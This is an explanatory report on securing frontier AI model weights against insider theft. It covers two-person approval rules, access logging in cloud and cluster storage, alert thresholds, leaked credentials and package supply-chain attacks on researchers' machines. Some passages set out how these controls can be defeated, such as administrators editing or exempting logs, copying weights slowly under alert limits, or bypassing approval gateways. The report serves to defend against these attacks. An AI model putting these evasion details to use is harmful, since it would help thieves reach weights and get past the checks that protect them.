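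A smaller pool of approvers makes it more likely that the thief's request goes to her accomplice. If approvers come only from the 20 people whom RAND allows to copy weights at SL3, the chance is 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. If the software picks an approver from whoever is on duty, and three people work each night shift, the thief can wait for a shift she shares with her accomplice, when the chance is 1 in 2.

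If the thief could cancel a request and draw a new approver each time, she would have an even chance of reaching her accomplice within 69 tries. The software should therefore send a resubmitted request back to the same approver and report anyone who cancels often.

Random assignment conflicts with the military's requirement that both people understand the task, because most of the 100 will know nothing about the project. For exports, a developer can use two approvers, one from the project who can judge the request and one assigned at random from outside it. If only two of the 100 are thieves and one of them makes the request, at least one approver must be honest. With a third thief, both approvers could be dishonest, but a plot among three people is harder to arrange and more likely to leak.

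RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. A colleague who knows the requester may notice such signs, but a randomly chosen approver would not. This is another reason to include someone from the project as an approver, provided that person can raise a concern without going through the requester's manager.

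### When approvers stop reading

The 1 percent figure holds only if honest approvers always reject malicious requests. In practice, the thief will write a plausible request, and some approvers will accept it without much thought. If an honest approver accepts a malicious request with probability *q*, the thief's chance of success with one randomly assigned approver is 1/99 + (98/99) × *q*.

| How often honest approvers accept a malicious request | Thief with no accomplice | Thief with one accomplice |
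|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 1% |
| 5 percent of the time | 5% | 6% |
| 20 percent of the time | 20% | 21% |

An attacker gains almost nothing from having an accomplice when approvers are careless, so a developer that already assigns approvers at random should put its remaining effort into keeping them attentive.

A short queue is the best protection against careless approval, so the 3,600 program loads should stay out of it. Each request should also show what would change. An approver is more likely to question "give 212 more people access to T1-pretrain-50000" than "Add group research-eval to reader list". Approvers also need to be able to refuse without embarrassment, which is hard when the requester is a senior colleague with a deadline.

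A developer can measure *q* by sending its approvers fake requests that they ought to refuse, much as RAND recommends sending fake phishing messages at SL2. If they accept 10 out of 50, *q* is probably between a tenth and a third. Even this rough estimate would be enough to show that the rule provides much less protection than the developer thinks.

Access can grow too far even when approvers read every request carefully. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to an imagined AI company based on public documents. They found that developers describe controls such as access restrictions without saying who writes the policy behind them, and that reviewers judge each code change separately rather than the combined effect. If ten requests in a month each add five people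 to a reader list for a good reason, the list grows by 50 without anyone approving the total. Because the study relied on public documents, companies may have policy owners they don't name. Either way, a simple remedy is to have one named person approve the maximum size of each list and have the software refuse additions beyond it.

### Emergencies

US nuclear rules allow people to deviate from the two-person rule in an emergency, which the Air Force defines as an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon or critical component. Practising a war plan does not qualify. The unit has to report any deviation afterwards, and other rules still apply, such as the ban on using a weapon without a valid order.

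Most emergencies at an AI developer threaten the schedule. If a crash at 3 a.m. leaves 10,000 GPUs idle, at an assumed cost of $2 an hour each, every ten minutes of waiting for an approver costs about $3,300. Paying a second engineer to be on call would be cheaper than letting the first work alone. A run can restart from its own checkpoint without approval, so an approver is needed only when an engineer has to open the storage directly.

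If the developer allows an emergency override, it should grant as little access as possible. It might let one engineer read and repair files inside protected storage for an hour, with an immediate alert to the security team and a review the next working day. It should never let anyone export files or change the logging, since neither will restart a training run. The developer should count how often people use the override. Five uses a month would suggest that the normal route is too slow, or that some staff are using the override to avoid it.

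RAND is stricter, and at SL3 it rules out even a "force submit" button that skips the two-person approval of security code. At SL5, the developer must follow its security policies even while the system is down, and if someone loses the key to a set of weights, the weights are permanently lost. Losing a rejected fine-tune this way would be tolerable, but losing the only copy of a finished model would be extremely expensive, so a developer that adopts the rule needs a second copy under a different key.

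One person should always be able to act alone to reduce access, for instance by cancelling a permission or disconnecting a server. Doing so by mistake disrupts some work but exposes nothing. Carlucci and colleagues found the reverse in the published frameworks, which named an authority for expanding a model's use before an audit but none for cutting it back.

### Administrators who control both approvals

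Administrators can defeat a two-person rule without an accomplice. Someone who manages employee accounts may be able to reset a colleague's security key, sign in as that colleague and approve their own request. Someone who manages the approval software can add a false name to the list of approvers, and someone who manages the storage may be able to bypass the software entirely.

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. His statement shows that the NSA did not think screening was enough, even though its screening was far stricter than any AI company's. It does not show how well the rule worked, or how the agency kept routine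 maintenance from producing too many requests for approval.

The Air Force's pairing rules suggest how to divide an administrator's powers. Entry controllers can't pair with people inside the zone, and similarly, the team that runs the approval software should not approve requests. People who know how to defeat a weapon's safeguards stay off the teams that handle weapons, and likewise, engineers who can bypass the gateway should not be on its reader lists. Nobody is allowed to know both lock combinations. In the same way, one team can control the encrypted files and another the keys, so that a storage administrator who copies the files can't decrypt them.

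Changes to the approver list and the approval software also need two people, preferably from different teams. Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes to the code that protects its weights, gives designated teams ownership of the most critical parts, and requires a cryptographic signature on every change. The signature makes it harder for an administrator to make a change under a colleague's name, unless the administrator can also issue new signing keys.

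A small company may have only three people who run all of these systems, and dividing the powers among them on paper will not make them independent of one another. The company could require one of the two approvals to come from someone outside the team, such as the senior executive who RAND recommends should approve full copies. That person will understand less about the request, but an administrator can't approve an export alone if they don't control the executive's account and security key.

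## Logging who reads the weights

An approver can judge a request before the weights move, but can't see what the requester does with the permission afterwards. To see that, the developer needs an access log, a record of which account read which file, when, and from which machine. The log helps the developer notice a theft, work out which copies the thief took, and clear colleagues who weren't involved, but it doesn't prevent theft.

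### What a useful record contains

Suppose an evaluation job reads the helpful-only variant T1-helpful-003, which the registry lists as 512 files. A good record of one file read would look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Example | How it helps an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Person and job | Evaluation job 88213, started by a named researcher | Leads to someone who can explain the read |
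| File and hash | Piece 417 of T1-helpful-003, with its hash | Identifies the contents even if someone has renamed the file |
| Bytes read | 3.9 GB of 3.9 GB | Distinguishes a full copy from a glance at the header |
| Machine | Node 1,204 of the evaluation cluster | Shows whether the weights went somewhere that may hold them |
| Time | September 2, 14:07:31 | Allows comparison with approvals and network traffic |
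| Stated purpose | Virology evaluation, request 5520 | Gives a claim to check against what the job did |
| Result | Allowed | Repeated refusals may be the first sign of an attack |

Few storage systems record all of this. They usually record a file's name but not its hash, so software has to look up the hash in the registry. The requester types the stated purpose, so a thief can enter a plausible false one. The stated purpose becomes useful when software checks that request 5520 exists and covers this copy, and that the job scheduler was running job 88213 on that machine at the time.

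### What RAND asks for at each level

At SL1, RAND wants a log of which account accessed the weights, "or the storage unit the weights are in", and when. A company could therefore comply by recording that someone opened a folder of 100 checkpoints, without recording which ones they read. RAND also bans shared accounts at this level, because a shared account's name might not identify the person who used it.

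SL2 covers much more, requiring the company to record every "sensitive interaction", which includes opening the weights directly, interacting with code that can access them, and changing any code or setting that affects security. The company must keep these records in a "write-but-no-edit system", where nobody can change an entry after it is added. Like the other SL2 rules, this one applies to every copy, so weights should only go to servers that already send their logs to the central system.

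RAND requires SL2 records to be reviewable but doesn't require regular review until SL3, so a company at SL2 could log a theft in full without anyone reading the log. At SL3, staff check a sample of interactions by hand, software looks for unusual activity, and the company tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights. At SL4, hardware protects the logs from editing, and any activity outside a small set of well-understood patterns raises an alert.

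### What the cloud providers record by default

Many developers rent cloud storage for at least some of their weights. The largest providers sell object storage, which keeps files in containers called buckets and handles each read as a separate request. None of the services described here logs ordinary reads unless the customer turns that logging on.

CloudTrail is the main log for S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). By default, it records when someone creates, changes or deletes a resource such as a bucket, but not when someone reads a file in it. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security guidance, recommends turning on read logging for any bucket with sensitive data.

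Even then, a customer can easily leave gaps. AWS's *Logging data events* lists each type of storage separately, so a team that logs reads from ordinary buckets also has to select S3 Express buckets if it uses them. Snapshots of server disks are another entry. If a server has cached a model on its disk, someone could read the weights from a snapshot of that disk without touching the original bucket.

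S3's other log, server access logging, is free apart from storage and is also off by default. Most records arrive within a few hours, but AWS does not guarantee delivery, and its *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". The log may miss some requests for about an hour after the developer turns it on, so the developer should turn it on well before moving any weights into the bucket.

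AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail, which delivers read records every five minutes and lets the customer check them for tampering. The free log records file sizes and attempts to sign in with invalid credentials, which CloudTrail does not, so a developer can use CloudTrail as its main record and the free log as a cross-check.

Google also leaves read logs off by default. Even when they are on, they omit the identity and network address of a signed-in person who downloads a file through a browser outside Google's management console, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. Someone is unlikely to download 2 TB that way, but a 150 MB adapter is an ordinary browser download. Google suggests using its separate usage logs for such cases. Its audit logs also miss all access to files that someone has made public, which is when a developer would most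 want to know who read them.

Google's service lets a program attach up to four extra pieces of information to each request, such as a job number, a user and a justification, which is a simple way to record the stated purpose. The gateway should supply these values, because a researcher's own script could send anything.

Azure records reads, writes and deletions in separate categories, and Microsoft charges to export each one. Tenable's *4.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, a configuration check from a security company, lists logging for Azure's file storage as disabled by default. An older Tenable check describes the logging as best-effort, like Amazon's free log. Azure's newer logs include failed requests and details of how the requester signed in, according to Microsoft's *Azure resource logs for Azure Storage is now in public preview*.

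### File systems, key services and the registry

On large clusters, weights often sit on a parallel file system such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale, which spreads each file across many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read it at once. A log of file openings can show who opened a checkpoint and when, but not necessarily how much they read, because the data comes from many servers. The file system may also trust each machine to report who its user is, in which case a machine's administrator could read the weights under a colleague's name.

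Both systems can record file openings, but whether a particular cluster does so depends on its version and settings. The quickest way to find out is to read a harmless test file from an ordinary account and look for the record.

A key management service can fill some of these gaps. If every model has its own encryption key, a machine must request that key before it can use the files, and the service can record each request. The log is short because a machine needs only one key to read hundreds of files. But the log doesn't show which files the machine then read, or whether a program kept the key and used it again the next day.

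The registry gateway's logs can provide the most information about why someone wants a copy, since the gateway handles the request. If the gateway issues credentials instead of sending the weights itself, it can't record the reads that follow, and it never records access that bypasses it.

| Where the developer records reads | On by default? | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, CloudTrail | No | $0.10 per 100,000 records, plus storage | Storage types that nobody selected, failed sign-ins |
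| Amazon S3, server access logs | No | Storage only, if delivered to a bucket | Any record, since delivery is best-effort |
| Google Cloud Storage | No | $0.50 per GiB of logs | Public files, and who made some browser downloads |
| Azure Blob Storage | No | A charge for exporting logs | Some requests, at least in the older logging system |
| Lustre, IBM Storage Scale | Depends on the cluster, so test it | Storage and some load on the system | Bytes read, and the true user if a machine misreports it |
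| Key management service | Depends on the service | Small, because there are few records | Which files the machine read, and any reuse of the key |
| Registry gateway | Yes, if the developer builds it in | Engineering time | Reads that bypass it |

These logs are most useful together. If the storage log shows a read that the gateway never approved, someone has found a way around the gateway.

### Shared accounts and caches

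Programs often read weights through a service account, and several people's jobs may share one. If 40 researchers submit evaluations that all run as "eval-runner", the log contains thousands of entries under that account but no researchers' names. One of them could change an evaluation script to copy the weights, and the log would not show who did it.

The job scheduler can fix this, because it records who submitted each job. It can give every job its own short-lived identity, linked to that person, so that the log shows both the program and the person who submitted it. Records for AI agents should likewise identify the agent, the person who started it and the task. If one agent starts another, the second agent's records should still lead back to the person who started the first.

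Caches can hide reads from the central log. In the earlier example, 30 servers load a model four times a day, or 3,600 times a month. If each server keeps a copy on its own disk, the central log may record only the first 30 loads. The other 3,570 would come from the local copies, and an intruder who got into one of the servers could read its copy without appearing in the central log.

The developer can keep the cached files encrypted and have the server fetch the key each time it loads the model, without saving the key to disk. The key service's log then records all 3,600 loads. The server should also log each time the cached files are opened, since an administrator might copy the weights from the server's memory or disk while a job is running. The developer should not fully trust that local log, because whoever controls the server can probably alter it.

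### A million records from one job

Logging every read produces a lot of data. If a job starts on 2,000 machines and each reads the 500 files of a checkpoint, the storage system makes 1,000,000 records. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 records, so logging that start costs $1. A company whose jobs add up to 100 such starts a day would pay $36,500 a year, which is very little next to the cost of a cluster that size.

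The bill can grow if software splits its downloads, because each request creates a separate record. A program that reads a 4 GB file in 100 MB parts makes 40 requests. If every machine downloaded all 500 files this way, each job start would produce 40 million records and cost $40, and the yearly bill would be about $1.5 million. A developer can reduce the bill by using larger parts or by having each machine read only the files it needs.

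AWS (2025) noted that these records can arrive at a rate of thousands per minute and introduced five-minute summaries of them. AWS can group the summaries by user or by resource and count how often each user opened each resource. The summaries give staff less to search, but AWS charges for them in addition to the individual records.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the logging system can't keep up. If a million records arrive within ten minutes, the system must handle almost 1,700 a second. Blocking every read until logging recovers would leave an expensive cluster idle, but allowing unlogged reads would give an attacker a reason to overload the log. A reasonable compromise is to let approved jobs continue and store their records locally until the system catches up, while refusing new requests from people.

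### Two hundred false alarms a day

Nobody can read 100 million records a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. This is easier if the software first groups the reads into sessions, where one session is everything one machine reads for one job. If 100 jobs start each day on 2,000 machines each, there are 200,000 sessions a day.

If the software wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless sessions, it will still raise 200 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours a day, or about nine full-time staff if the team covers weekends. If there is one real theft a year, staff would dismiss 73,000 false alarms for every true one. They would soon stop looking closely, much like approvers with too many requests.

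Checking each job as a whole instead of each machine separately helps most, because the 2,000 machines in a job normally do almost the same thing. With 100 job starts a day and the same 0.1 percent error rate, the software would raise one false alarm every ten days on average. A thief might hide by using just one of the 2,000 machines, so the software should also compare the machines and report any that read something the others did not.

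Another option is to raise an alarm only when two separate signals occur together, such as an unfamiliar machine and an unusually large read. If each signal wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sessions and the errors are independent, this would cause a false alarm in one session in a million, or one every five days. But if each signal catches 80 percent of thefts, requiring both catches only 64 percent. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a single change to the training software can set off several signals at once.

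In RAND's approach at SL4, staff describe the few patterns of legitimate use, and anything else raises an alert. Staff investigate each alert and either add the activity to the list of legitimate patterns or treat it as a breach. RAND says this may not be feasible for all of a company's systems, but weights are a good place to start because relatively few programs need to read them. The list could grow every time someone wants to close an alert, until it allows almost anything, so a second person should approve each addition.

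### Which reads deserve an alert, and who responds

The best signals are events that should almost never happen, so that even one is worth someone's time.

| Event | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The log stops, or someone changes what it records | A fault, or preparation for theft | Page the security team immediately |
| Someone opens a decoy copy | An intruder, or the developer's own search for copies | Page immediately, unless a search is scheduled |
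| A person reads SL3 weights without going through the gateway | Someone has bypassed the approvals | Page immediately |
| A job reads a copy that its approval does not list | A mistake in a script, or a misused account | Investigate the same day |
| One account gets refusals from several unrelated projects | Someone may be looking for a way in | Investigate the same day |
| One person's reads outside scheduled jobs exceed 1 percent of a model | Slow copying | Investigate the same day |
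| A researcher reads weights at 3 a.m. | A deadline | Keep the record, but raise no alert |

The 1 percent rule is meant to catch someone who copies a model slowly. A thief who copies 5 GB a day would have the whole 2 TB model in 400 days, and no single day would look unusual. If the software keeps a running total for each person and model, the thief reaches the 20 GB limit after four days. RAND recommends similar totals for detecting suspicious queries to a model, which an attacker can spread over many small sessions. The total should include checkpoints and fine-tunes of the same model, or a thief could take a little from each without reaching the limit.

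Labs could adapt OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing urgent alerts, though it covers suspicious behaviour by models and not reads of weights. The company also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so the two steps together can take an hour. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. For weights, the security team should respond together with someone from outside the project, because a member of the research team might be the thief.

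An hour may also be too long. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could send out 45 GB in that time, about 2 percent of the model. At 10 gigabits per second, it would be 4.5 TB, more than two full copies. Fast alerts are therefore most useful on networks that also limit outgoing data, and can do little to protect an adapter. For reads that warrant an immediate page, software should suspend the account before people investigate.

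Staff should also check some sessions that raised no alert, as RAND requires at SL3. They should pick these at random from the sessions in which people read weights directly. If 200 of the day's 200,000 sessions are of this kind, 20 checks a day would cover a tenth of them, and a thief who read weights on 20 different days would have an 88 percent chance of being checked at least once. Spread across all 200,000 sessions, the same 20 checks would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a particular session. Each check might take five minutes, or under two hours a day for all 20. A check helps only if the reviewer recognises the theft, so a project lead should confirm that the reads fit the project's work.

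Someone outside the security team should review the team's own reads of the weights. RAND also wants staff at SL4 to know how to report to an outside body, such as the FBI, if they suspect illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

### Keeping administrators from altering the log

An administrator who steals weights has a reason to edit the log, which is easiest when the same people control both the weights and the log. Amazon's free S3 log, in its simplest setup, must go to a bucket in the same AWS account as the weights, so whoever runs that account may be able to delete the evidence. CloudTrail can send its records to a different account. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026), customers have also been able to send the free log to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. From there, they can send it to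 another account.

The security team should own the account that receives the logs, and storage administrators should have no access to it. The storage system needs permission only to add records. The security team shouldn't be able to edit the records either, which is the purpose of RAND's rule at SL2.

Hashes make tampering detectable. Each batch of records includes the hash of the previous batch, so if someone changes an old entry, its batch's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next batch. The system should also sign each hash, as with registry entries, so that an attacker can't hide a change by recalculating the hashes. These measures protect only records that have already arrived, so they don't help if an administrator switches off logging before the theft.

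Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that customers can exempt particular accounts, such as those used for internal testing, from Data Access logging. This setting is easy to overlook, and a dishonest administrator could use it to exempt their own account for ten minutes. The change should still appear in Google's separate log of administrative changes, which customers can't turn off. Like any other change to logging, an exemption should require two people.

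A regular test can detect other gaps. Every five minutes, a small program reads a harmless file from the same storage as the weights, and the security team's software checks that a record of the read arrives. If three records in a row are missing, something has broken or someone has interfered. The developer can also compare logs that different teams run. A thief who deletes a read from the storage log would also have to delete the record of the key request and the job scheduler's entry.

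At SL4, RAND suggests sending logs to an otherwise isolated network through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. An attacker who controls every machine on the main network can't reach the stored records. But the attacker can send false records or none from then on, so the developer still needs the regular test reads and the comparison between logs.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. It did not say whether these logs cover reads of weights.

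### How long to keep records, and who may see them

A developer may learn of a theft long after it happens, for example when someone offers the weights for sale or a rival's model looks suspiciously similar. If the thief copied the model in June and the developer finds out the following March, a log that goes back only 90 days won't show the copying. AWS keeps 90 days of history for free, but it covers administrative actions, not reads of files.

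Storage costs are too low to justify deleting records early. At an assumed 1 KB each, 100 million records a day add up to 36.5 TB a year. Loading them into AWS's audit database would cost about $25,000 a year, including the first year of storage. If the records compress as well as those in AWS's pricing example, keeping a year's worth for longer would cost around $250 a month. AWS allows records to be kept for up to ten years.

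Privacy is a better reason to limit how long logs are kept, since they show when each person works and which projects they belong to. The developer could keep individual records for a year or two, then only the session summaries until a model is no longer valuable to thieves. At 1 KB each, the 200,000 summaries a day take up just 73 GB a year. Laws on monitoring staff differ between countries, so a company with offices in several may need different limits for each.

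The people who see the log could easily misuse it. A manager might use it to find out who works weekends, or who has stopped opening project files and may be about to leave. The company should restrict the log to security work and record every search of it. For routine checks, the software can replace names with codes and show only the team and project. A reviewer can ask for the name if something looks wrong.

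Cloud settings can undermine these limits. In Google's service, people with the ordinary log-viewing role cannot see read logs in their standard location without a more privileged role. But if a company copies those logs to a storage area of its own, anyone with permission to read logs there can see them. A team that exports logs to make them easier to search should check who else can open the copy.

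RAND wants staff to know about the monitoring because that may deter a dishonest employee. But it also helps a careful thief avoid anything that seems likely to raise an alert. At SL4, RAND wants some of the company's monitoring systems to be hidden from most employees. The company can do both by explaining what it records, why, for how long and who can look, while keeping the alert thresholds and decoys secret. It should also say that this log covers access to weights, and that any monitoring of employees' own devices has separate rules.

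How the company handles false alarms will probably affect trust more than the written policy. For a minor alert, the security team can ask the account's owner whether they made the read, preferably by phone in case an intruder is reading their messages. If someone else has taken over the account, an honest owner will say no, and the team will learn of the intrusion right away. Asking would warn a dishonest owner, so for the most serious events the team should cut off access before it calls. Staff are more likely to accept this if the company tells them in advance that some innocent people will lose access, and restores it quickly when they do.

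## Weights on laptops, notebooks and development machines

A storage log can show that a researcher downloaded a checkpoint to her laptop, but not what happened to the copy afterwards. She takes the laptop home, connects it to hotel networks and runs software on it that the security team has never reviewed. At SL2, RAND therefore requires developers to store weights "exclusively on servers, not on local devices, such as laptops".

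At SL1, RAND only expects staff to keep sensitive information on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud accounts. A developer that grades its copies can therefore allow SL1 copies on work laptops and keep anything graded higher on servers. A desktop computer with GPUs under someone's desk counts as a local device, like a laptop. A shared development machine in a data centre counts as a server if it has the access control and encryption that RAND asks for.

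In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' hardware and laptops despite the rule, though she expected developers to scale this back. She also guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2. A developer with weights on laptops has not finished SL2, so either her estimate was too optimistic or the laptops belonged to the companies she described as further behind. She stressed that nobody states these things publicly.

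### Why researchers copy models to their own machines

Researchers usually have practical reasons for keeping a local copy. Someone tracing a bug wants to stop the program at a particular line, look at the numbers and try again. If each two-minute test waits 40 minutes in the cluster's queue, ten tests take seven hours, compared with twenty minutes on a laptop. A researcher on a long flight may have no connection to the cluster, and a small model may run well on her own machine.

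The table is based on a good laptop with a 1 TB disk and 64 GB of memory. The first four rows are copies of the trillion-parameter model used as an example throughout.

| Copy | Size | Fits on the disk? | Runs on the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 12–14 TB | No | No |
| Weights in BF16 | 2 TB | No | No |
| Four-bit version | 500 GB | Yes | No, far too large for the memory |
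| Version compressed sixteenfold | 125 GB | Yes | No |
| 32-billion-parameter model in four bits | 16 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 | 14 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Up to 1 GB | Yes | Only if its base model does |

The copies on laptops are mostly small models and adapters, because few people have a reason to put a 500 GB file on a laptop that can't run it. Many of these copies are harmless, and RAND's rule doesn't apply to weights that don't need protection. But some do need protection and are easy to overlook, such as a small model trained to imitate a large closed one, or the virology adapter graded SL4 in the earlier example.

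### Credentials that open the central store

A laptop with no weights on it can still lead to their theft, because it holds the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the researcher uses to reach the central store. A token is a short string of characters that a program presents to prove which account it is using.

For a large model, losing a credential is usually worse than losing a local copy. A 1 TB disk holds at most two four-bit copies of the trillion-parameter model, while a credential gives access to everything its owner may read, which could be 30 full copies, or 60 TB. A thief can copy the token, which may be 40 characters long, and use it to download the weights directly to a rented server with a fast connection. At 1 gigabit per second, a full 2 TB copy takes about four and a half hours.

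For a small model, or an adapter whose base model is public, the copy on the device matters at least as much, because a thief who gets it does not need access to the central store.

Physical theft of a laptop is the easiest of these problems to handle. At SL2, RAND recommends encrypting every corporate disk and making it easy and blame-free to report a lost device, so that staff do it quickly and the company can deactivate the device remotely. As on a server, disk encryption doesn't protect against malicious software while the machine is running. RAND cites the case of LastPass, a password manager company, where attackers hacked an employee's home computer and used it to take a corporate vault.

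### Leaked keys at Microsoft and xAI

RAND's list of real incidents also includes Microsoft's exposure of 38 TB of data in 2023. Microsoft's AI researchers had published open-source material on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a link for downloading files from the company's cloud storage. The security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account. The account contained backups of two employees' workstations, which included passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. The link also let anyone who had it alter the files.

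Backup software had copied those two employees' machines, credentials included, into a storage account that someone else then opened to the public, so the data was exposed without either of them losing a laptop. A developer that keeps weights off laptops should also check what its laptop backups contain and who can read them.

In 2025, an xAI employee accidentally published a key on GitHub. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, it gave direct access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

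As far as is publicly known, the key let its holder send prompts to the models but not download their weights. That is still serious for unreleased models, and leaking a storage key the same way would have exposed the weights. Such leaks are common: RAND cites a search of every package on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, that found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud. The two-month delay at xAI was more avoidable than the leak, since a warning sent only to the person who made the mistake may go unread.

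### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, used his valid account to take more than two thousand pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he was running an AI company in China.

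Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Stealing AI Secrets* reports that Linwei Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the total in a later indictment as more than 1,000 files. Over a year, that averages about three a day, which would not stand out on a chart of network traffic.

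The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The prosecutors did not list model weights among the secrets. A 2 TB set of weights is too large to move through a note-taking app, so the case is weak evidence about how someone would steal a large model. It is much better evidence about the theft of small files from a work laptop, such as training recipes and configuration files that contain passwords.

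A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. RAND suggests warning staff that the company will prosecute theft aggressively. Ding's sentence of under a year makes that warning a weaker deterrent than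 the original charges, which carried up to 15 years each, might have suggested.

McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, concludes that companies have to monitor how staff use their systems as well as who can get in, since Ding used routine credentials and approved tools. Prosecutors said that Google had detected unusual activity and reported it. But Ding had been able to upload files for almost a year.

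### Poisoned software packages in 2026

Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public catalogues such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If an attacker slips a malicious version of a package into a catalogue, it runs on the machine of anyone who installs it. Researchers install packages frequently, often on the laptop that holds their credentials.

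On May 11, 2026, a group known as TeamPCP hijacked the release process of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The malware collected credentials for cloud providers, AI tools, messaging apps and the systems that build software. It also attached itself to the programming tools Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, so that it would run again each time the programmer opened them.

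Two AI developers have confirmed that the attack reached staff machines. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that it affected two employees' devices. The attackers took a limited set of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories held the certificates that show an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask everyone with its Mac apps to update. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached its intellectual property or used the credentials.

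Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces Mistral's part of the incident to one developer's device. A worm published malicious versions of the company's packages, which stayed in the catalogues for about three hours. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral said its research and testing environments were untouched but confirmed that the attackers had entered a code management system. TechRadar also reports that TeamPCP advertised what it had taken.

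These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company reports losing weights, but they show how little the attackers needed. If one of the infected devices had belonged to one of the 48 people who can read the base model in the earlier example, and had held a long-lived key to the central store, the malware could have collected that key too.

The attacks have continued, and not only through packages. Notebookcheck reports that TeamPCP used a compromised developer's device to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for Visual Studio Code. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October, attackers used a leaked master key to hijack releases of LiteLLM, a program for connecting to many AI models, and published a version that steals credentials. The same month, someone poisoned a package from Tensorlake, a company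 that sells isolated environments for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It ran on the developer's workstation, outside those isolated environments.

After an earlier attack through a package called Axios, OpenAI had begun to roll out a setting that refuses packages published too recently. The two infected devices did not have it yet, and OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the download. A one-day wait would also have kept out the malicious Mistral packages and the Tensorlake one, which researchers detected about 11 minutes after its release. The wait also delays security fixes, but RAND allows two days for installing critical ones at SL3.

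Checking where a package came from would have helped less, because the TanStack attackers used the project's real release process and their versions carried valid certificates of origin.

### Notebooks

A notebook is a document that combines code, results and notes, and lets a researcher run the code one piece at a time. Jupyter is the best-known notebook program. Notebooks suit exploratory work on models, but the features that make them convenient also create weaknesses.

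The most common problem is a stored key. A researcher pastes an access token into a notebook to load a model, and the token is saved in the file. If she deletes that line, the token may survive in the notebook's printed output or in the command history that Python's interactive tools keep in her home folder. Anyone she sends the notebook to can read whatever is still in the file, as can anyone on the internet if she publishes it on GitHub.

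Each notebook has a process that keeps its data in memory until someone stops it, and researchers often leave these processes running for days to avoid reloading a model. If a researcher loads a checkpoint under a one-day permission and leaves the process running, the weights stay in memory after the permission expires, and she can still save them to a file a week later. The system that grants the permission therefore has to stop the process when the permission ends.

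A notebook server also runs whatever code it receives. By default, Jupyter accepts connections only from the same machine and requires a token. Researchers who want to reach their notebook from elsewhere sometimes turn off both protections, and then anyone who can connect to the server can run commands with the researcher's permissions. Hosted notebooks avoid that mistake, but they still run code that other people wrote. RAND cites a 2022 case in which a researcher showed how to run arbitrary code through Colab, Google's notebook service.

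Libraries that load models keep copies of them. Hugging Face's software saves each downloaded model in a hidden folder in the user's home directory by default. A researcher who opens a company model in a notebook on her laptop may leave 14 GB of weights there without deciding to save them.

### Moving the work to remote machines

The first control is to give researchers a remote workstation, a machine in the data centre that they use from their laptop. The code, credentials and weights stay on the remote machine, and the laptop only displays text or images. This also removes most of the reasons for copying weights to a laptop, if researchers can get a remote machine quickly. A developer could keep a few GPUs free for short debugging jobs, with no queue, because a researcher who waits 40 minutes for a two-minute test will look for another way to run it.

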